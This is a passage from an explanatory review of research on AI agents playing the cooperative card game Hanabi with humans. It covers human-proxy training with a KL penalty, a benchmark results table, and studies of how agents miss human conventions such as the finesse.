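The proxies learned from a much larger private collection of 147,621 games from hanab.live, a site popular with serious players. Plain clones of these players were fragile. Two copies of a two-player clone scored zero in 11% to 18% of games, and three copies of a three-player clone scored zero in 66% to 76%. The organisers therefore improved the clones by self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. Training minimises

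L = (1 − λ) L_RL + λ D(π_clone ‖ π_proxy)

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss. As in piKL, a larger λ keeps the policy closer to people. The finished proxies scored zero in fewer than 1% of games, and the two-player proxies averaged about 22.8 points with their own copies. They predicted 63% of the moves in unseen human games, slightly fewer than the clones did.

Dizdarević and colleagues tested the penalty's effect by training otherwise identical two-player agents with different values of λ. Without the penalty, the agent predicted only 33% of human moves and played badly with the clone it had started from, although it scored well with a copy of itself. At λ = 0.13, it predicted 61% and had the best self-play score, 23.4. So an agent that starts out playing like humans soon stops doing so if training rewards only points.

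The proxies' play also looks human on simple measures, such as how often they give a hint when a token is available. In one game the organisers examined move by move, a proxy pair followed the site's published conventions on 58 of 66 turns. But people had not yet played with the proxies, so these checks compare them only with records of human play.

#### The first results

| Agent | Human data used | Two players | Three players |
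|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
| BR-BC | Released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Clone improved by self-play with a penalty | Released games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions in its prompt | Written conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Plain clone | Released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |
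| BR-BC with the private games | All 147,621 games | 22.6 | 18.8 |

With two players, the off-belief agent beat every agent that learned from the released games. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods make poor use of small human datasets. The last row suggests that human data helps when there is enough of it, since BR-BC gains 3.2 points in two-player games and overtakes the off-belief agent. However, this BR-BC agent trained with a partner cloned from the same games the proxies learned from, so the test favours it.

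Fictitious co-play, which did well in Overcooked, scored only 14 points here. Its pool had 144 partners, more than the original 96, but each was trained by self-play and had its own private signals. People use a different system for their hints, and even a larger pool of self-play partners may never include it. The organisers trained only one such agent, so a better version might score higher.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from January 2025, was not trained for Hanabi and played only 100 games for each number of players. Adding the written conventions to its prompt raised its two-player average from 5.4 to 9.9. Much stronger models now exist, so these scores are a poor guide to how well a current model could play with the same instructions.

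The scoring rule also affects this table. Other-Play and fictitious co-play have almost the same two-player average, but Other-Play has a median score of 19 and fictitious co-play has a median of 16. Other-Play scored 19 or more in at least half of its games, and it must have scored very little in many of the rest.

#### Which people the proxies represent

The choice of human model can change a score by more than most differences between methods. The off-belief agent averages 21.0 points with these proxies, but agents of the same kind averaged 16.8 with the earlier model that imitated online players. The new proxies play more reliably, and they learned from people who share a system of conventions. A high score with them suggests that an agent will play well with that community, but is weak evidence of how it would do with beginners.

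The released games are also unusually good. None ended with the loss of all three lives, the lowest score was 13, and the two-player average was 23.4. An agent trained only on these games gets few examples of misunderstandings with serious consequences.

Playing like a person is also a different skill from playing well with one. On unseen two-player games, the plain clone trained on the released games predicted 46% of human moves and BR-BC only 25%, but BR-BC scored 17 points more with the proxies. Unlike the clone, BR-BC has had long practice at keeping games from ending early.

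### The conventions that agents miss

The proxies' scores show whether a partnership works, but not which human habits an agent has failed to learn. Two studies from 2026 address this with the convention gap, which compares how often played cards should fail, judging by literal information alone, with how often they actually fail.

The literal part requires only counting. In an example from Fukushima and colleagues, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and that its number is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. Once the player excludes the copies they can see, eight cards remain possible: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, the blue 2 and the blue 5, and two blue 4s. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s can go on a stack, so the chance that playing the card fails is 5/8.

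#### Reading people's hints

In Eger's games, the agent changed at random each game, which makes the comparison between agents fairer than if people had chosen their own partners. The gap for people's plays was 24 percentage points with Full, 20 with Intentional and 6 with Outer. All 22 people who played at least three games each with Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full, so the difference doesn't come from better players being paired with better agents.

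Full differs from Intentional only in that it also assumes the person's hints are suggestions to play or discard. Full's own plays had a gap of 17 points as a result, so it picked up information that people had put into their choice of hint. But 15% of its plays failed, whereas Intentional played almost only cards that were certain to be playable and almost never failed. The lives lost by interpreting hints too eagerly can outweigh the points gained, and Intentional's teams had the highest average under the strict scoring rule, at 12.1 points.

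Some evidence suggests that people notice when an agent uses hints this way. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2019 study with 246 completed surveys. In that study, 41% of people thought an agent that reasoned about implied meaning was human, compared with 24% for an agent that chose hints by how much information they gave.

#### Hints about a different card

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, looked for situations where people and off-belief agents differ, and found less disagreement than the overall figures suggest. When a partner names a colour and the player immediately plays a card the hint touched, the gap is 41 points for people and 40 for the fifth-level agent. This habit accounts for three quarters of the agent's total gap.

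People outperform the agents in a rarer situation, where the hint points to one card and the player plays another. For example, a partner might point out a 3 when no stack is ready for one. A player who knows the convention may infer that they also hold the missing 2, in a position the convention specifies, and play that card first. Hanab.live players call this move a finesse.

In 193 cases, a person played a card that no hint had touched, right after a colour hint to a different card. Judging by literal information alone, 70% of these plays should have failed, but only 6% did. All plays that followed a colour hint to another card made up 2.6% of people's plays and 0.3% of the agent's. Their actual failure rate was lower than expected by 61 percentage points for people and 14 for the agent.

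Fukushima and Puphal found the same pattern in the games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. Both collections come from hanab.live, so the second confirms the pattern for that community but not for casual players. Even near strangers had a gap of about 22 points, which suggests that they had learned the system before they met.

Off-belief agents may be unable to learn a finesse because of how they interpret hints. Each level assumes that past moves came from the level below. If the lower level never used a hint about one card to call for another, the next level has no basis for inferring that meaning, and adding more levels would not help much. The fifth-level agent still averages 24.2 points with a copy of itself, far above the human pairs' 18.5, so an agent can play excellent Hanabi without this convention. Not knowing it becomes a problem when the agent's partner is a person who expects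 it to understand a finesse.

#### Whether an agent can do without a habit

Fukushima and Puphal also removed habits from the fifth-level agent to see how many points each was worth. When they stopped both players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the team lost only 2.0 points, because it played many of the same cards a turn later. When they stopped both players from ever playing a card known only by colour, the team lost 5.8 points. A habit can therefore account for much of the gap and still be easy to replace, as long as the partner can convey the same information another way. The agents did not retrain after these changes, and might have lost fewer points if they had.

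#### What a clone keeps

If people's rare conventions matter to experienced players, a clone used to train or test agents should have them too. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the released two-player games and studied it with a fifth-level off-belief agent as its partner, because two copies of the clone lost every game. The clone had learned to play a newly drawn card after a colour hint as reliably as the agent does. After a colour hint to another card, though, its gap was −6 points, compared with 61 for people. When it played a newly drawn card that had received no hint, it failed 95% of the time.

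They attribute this to how rarely such plays appear in the data. Cloning itself can work, since a clone of the off-belief agent, trained on the same amount of play, kept most of its source's habits. But the partner in the test was the off-belief agent, which doesn't use finesses, so a clone of human players that had learned to respond to finesses perfectly would still have misread its hints and lost lives. Pairing that clone with people who use finesses would distinguish between the two explanations, too little data and a mismatched partner.

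The proxies in the public challenge learned from about 60 times as many two-player games and then improved through self-play, so they may have kept more of these habits, but Fukushima and Puphal did not measure whether they did. If the proxies lack the finesse, an agent could reach the top of the challenge without learning it and then disappoint the kind of player whose games the organisers collected.
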